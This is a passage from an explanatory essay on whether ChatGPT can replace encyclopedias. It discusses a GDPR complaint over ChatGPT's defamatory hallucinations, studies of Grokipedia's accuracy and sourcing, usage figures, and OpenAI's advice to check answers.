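The Decoder reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and researching ways to make its models more accurate. According to noyb, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes "clearly isn't enough" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*). The court in Georgia gave such notices considerable weight, but it was applying different law.

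The regulators have not decided who is right. In its complaint, noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality and that Norway should handle the case, but the Irish authority took the lead. The last entry in noyb's case log dates from June 2025, and the case was still pending 20 months after the filing.

### An encyclopedia that AI writes

If the problem is a lack of stable text, a language model could write an encyclopedia for publication. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in October 2025 with Grokipedia. Its model, Grok, writes the articles, every visitor sees the same version, and readers can suggest corrections.

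Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles at launch with their Wikipedia counterparts and found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies. An entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

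Where Grok's articles departed from Wikipedia's, they cited worse sources. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited a source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the Wikipedia versions. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, and Wikipedia's blacklist favors Wikipedia, but independent ratings of the websites gave a similar result.

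Saeed and Razniewski checked Grokipedia on the same 1,000 heavily edited subjects as GPT-5-mini. The grader found 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims false, compared with 0.8% of the claims GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. Copying from a good encyclopedia evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy if a model then rewrites and extends the text.

Bill Adair, who founded the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the entries about himself in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. Grok seemed to have made up seven of the details, such as an award from Manhattan College. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002.

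Grokipedia's article about Adair contained 5.7 errors per 1,000 words. At that rate a 700-word article would still contain four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Adair nevertheless praised Grok for finding details on obscure websites, and he faulted Wikipedia's article for dwelling on trivial events, underplaying larger ones and including no criticism of his work.

In the first months of Grokipedia's correction system, a typical suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. But DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after late April 2026 on the pages they sampled, and by August 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add SpaceX's June stock market launch. The correction log had also become unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March caused it to show many accepted corrections as rejected.

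Adair reports that the site started updating again in late September. DiResta and Robertson don't regard AI writing as the fatal flaw, and their findings fit that view. They think an encyclopedia that combined AI with human editors could cover more than Wikipedia does. A form for suggesting corrections is useful only while somebody maintains the system behind it.

### Who asks ChatGPT, and where its answers come from

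In a study of consumer accounts, 49% of ChatGPT messages asked for information or advice, according to OpenAI's September 2025 summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Another 40% requested a piece of work, such as a draft or code, and 11% were personal expression or play. The first category, "Asking", is much broader than looking up facts because it includes requests for advice on what to do.

The study's narrower category, "Seeking Information", is closer to what people do with an encyclopedia. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that this category grew from 14% to 24% of use in a year. ChatGPT users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so 24% would be about 600 million a day.

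Triedman and Mantzarlis report that English Wikipedia articles with a Grokipedia counterpart had 4.9 billion human page views in October 2025, or 69% of the site's total. The whole site therefore had about 7.1 billion views, or 230 million a day. Wikipedia's page views and ChatGPT's total don't measure the same thing, because one visit to Wikipedia can answer several questions, one question to ChatGPT can take several messages, and ChatGPT's total covers all languages. But people were using ChatGPT to find information on a scale comparable to that of the largest encyclopedia.

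The usage figures don't show how many people check what they read. In each case here, somebody with inside knowledge discovered the error. Riehl was on the foundation's board, and Holmen and Adair were reading about themselves. The Which? survey found that many people trust AI search results, but few can have that kind of knowledge about most of what they look up.

Chatbots depend on the encyclopedias they might replace. In *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot that checked its statements against Wikipedia reached 97.3% factual accuracy in simulated conversations. It outperformed GPT-4 by 3.9% on well-known subjects, 38.6% on obscure ones and 51.0% on recent ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a chatbot with a large memory still benefits from an encyclopedia because its memory is less reliable on obscure and recent subjects.

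Wikipedia remains a major source for chatbots. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,000 of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers. The Grokipedia citations appeared most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. A mistake can therefore pass from Wikipedia into Grokipedia and then into a ChatGPT answer with a link. If Wikipedia's editors fix the mistake, Grokipedia's copy may stay wrong, as it would have for five months in 2026.

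A reader who gets Wikipedia's facts from ChatGPT may never visit Wikipedia, and so may never notice an error there or become an editor. Adair already describes Wikipedia's editors as overworked. If half of an article's readers left for ChatGPT, a mistake in it would take about twice as long, on average, to be reported, assuming the remaining readers were as observant as those who left. ChatGPT could repeat the mistake in the meantime.

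News publishers have a similar complaint, but they need visitors for income, and ChatGPT often answers questions about the news without linking to the outlet that reported the story. If reporters lose their jobs as a result, both chatbots and encyclopedias will have fewer good sources on recent events.

### The case for replacing the encyclopedia

ChatGPT can answer questions about subjects that have no encyclopedia article. In Saeed and Razniewski's random sample, 43% of the subjects that GPT-5-mini selected to write about had no Wikipedia article of their own. Some may have been too minor to need one, but people may still want to know about them.

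Even when an encyclopedia has an article on a subject, it may not answer the reader's question. Someone who wants to know why the Copenhagen interpretation troubles some physicists might have to read three long articles and combine them. ChatGPT can combine the material in one answer, explain unfamiliar terms, and try again with an example. It can also ask about the reader's circumstances, whereas an encyclopedia article has to serve everyone. Britannica itself argued in 2006 that a general article must leave out what would distract its readers.

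Encyclopedias have always contained errors, and ChatGPT's error rates are falling. An answer based on a web search can include events that an encyclopedia's editors haven't covered yet. People also learn as much about politics from chatbots as from doing their own searches.

This is a strong case for using ChatGPT to find and understand information. It is weaker where the value of a reference work doesn't depend on the quality of a single answer. A lower error rate wouldn't have given Holmen a text to correct or, if Riehl had published, given his readers a stable source to consult. The argument from breadth also has a weakness, because ChatGPT's advantage is greatest on subjects without an article, where readers are least able to check the answer.

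### OpenAI's own advice

OpenAI doesn't recommend ChatGPT as a replacement for a reference work. It tells users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source", to verify quotations, data and references, and to open the links when accuracy matters. It also warns that ChatGPT may present one perspective as the absolute truth or misrepresent how much scientists agree.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave similar advice after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports that Turley expected people to use ChatGPT as a second opinion, and that OpenAI would keep telling them to double-check its answers until it was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains".

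No encyclopedia has met that standard. *Nature*'s experts found faults in Britannica, which experts had also written. Companies also have legal reasons to issue warnings, as the Walters ruling shows, so the advice alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT is unfit to answer a particular question.

Nobody will verify everything, and a user who did would save little time by asking ChatGPT. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose an answer has a 6% chance of containing an error, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, and a five-minute check would always find any error. The check is then worthwhile if an error would be worse for the user than losing about 83 minutes. A wrong date in a pub quiz wouldn't be that bad, but a missed voting deadline or a wrong tax limit easily could be.

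### Which questions suit which source

For well-documented facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital or the cause of the tides, ChatGPT can replace an encyclopedia for most everyday purposes. Users can also ask it for a simpler explanation. It is a better starting point for someone who doesn't know what a thing is called, because an encyclopedia is hard to search without the right word.

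A student or journalist who needs to cite something or quote it exactly should use ChatGPT to find the source, then cite or quote the source itself. For rules that depend on where somebody lives or that changed recently, such as voting deadlines and tax allowances, the best source is the official page that sets out the rule, because an encyclopedia may be as outdated as ChatGPT's training data.

On contested subjects, ChatGPT is useful for setting out arguments and answering objections. Wikipedia is better for finding out whether an account is disputed, because readers can see what editors have changed and why they disagreed. Neither replaces reading the people who hold the views.

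ChatGPT is least suitable for questions about obscure or private people, where it may attach an invented story to a few true details. Wikipedia often has no article about such people, but a reader who finds nothing is better off than one who believes what ChatGPT wrote about Holmen.
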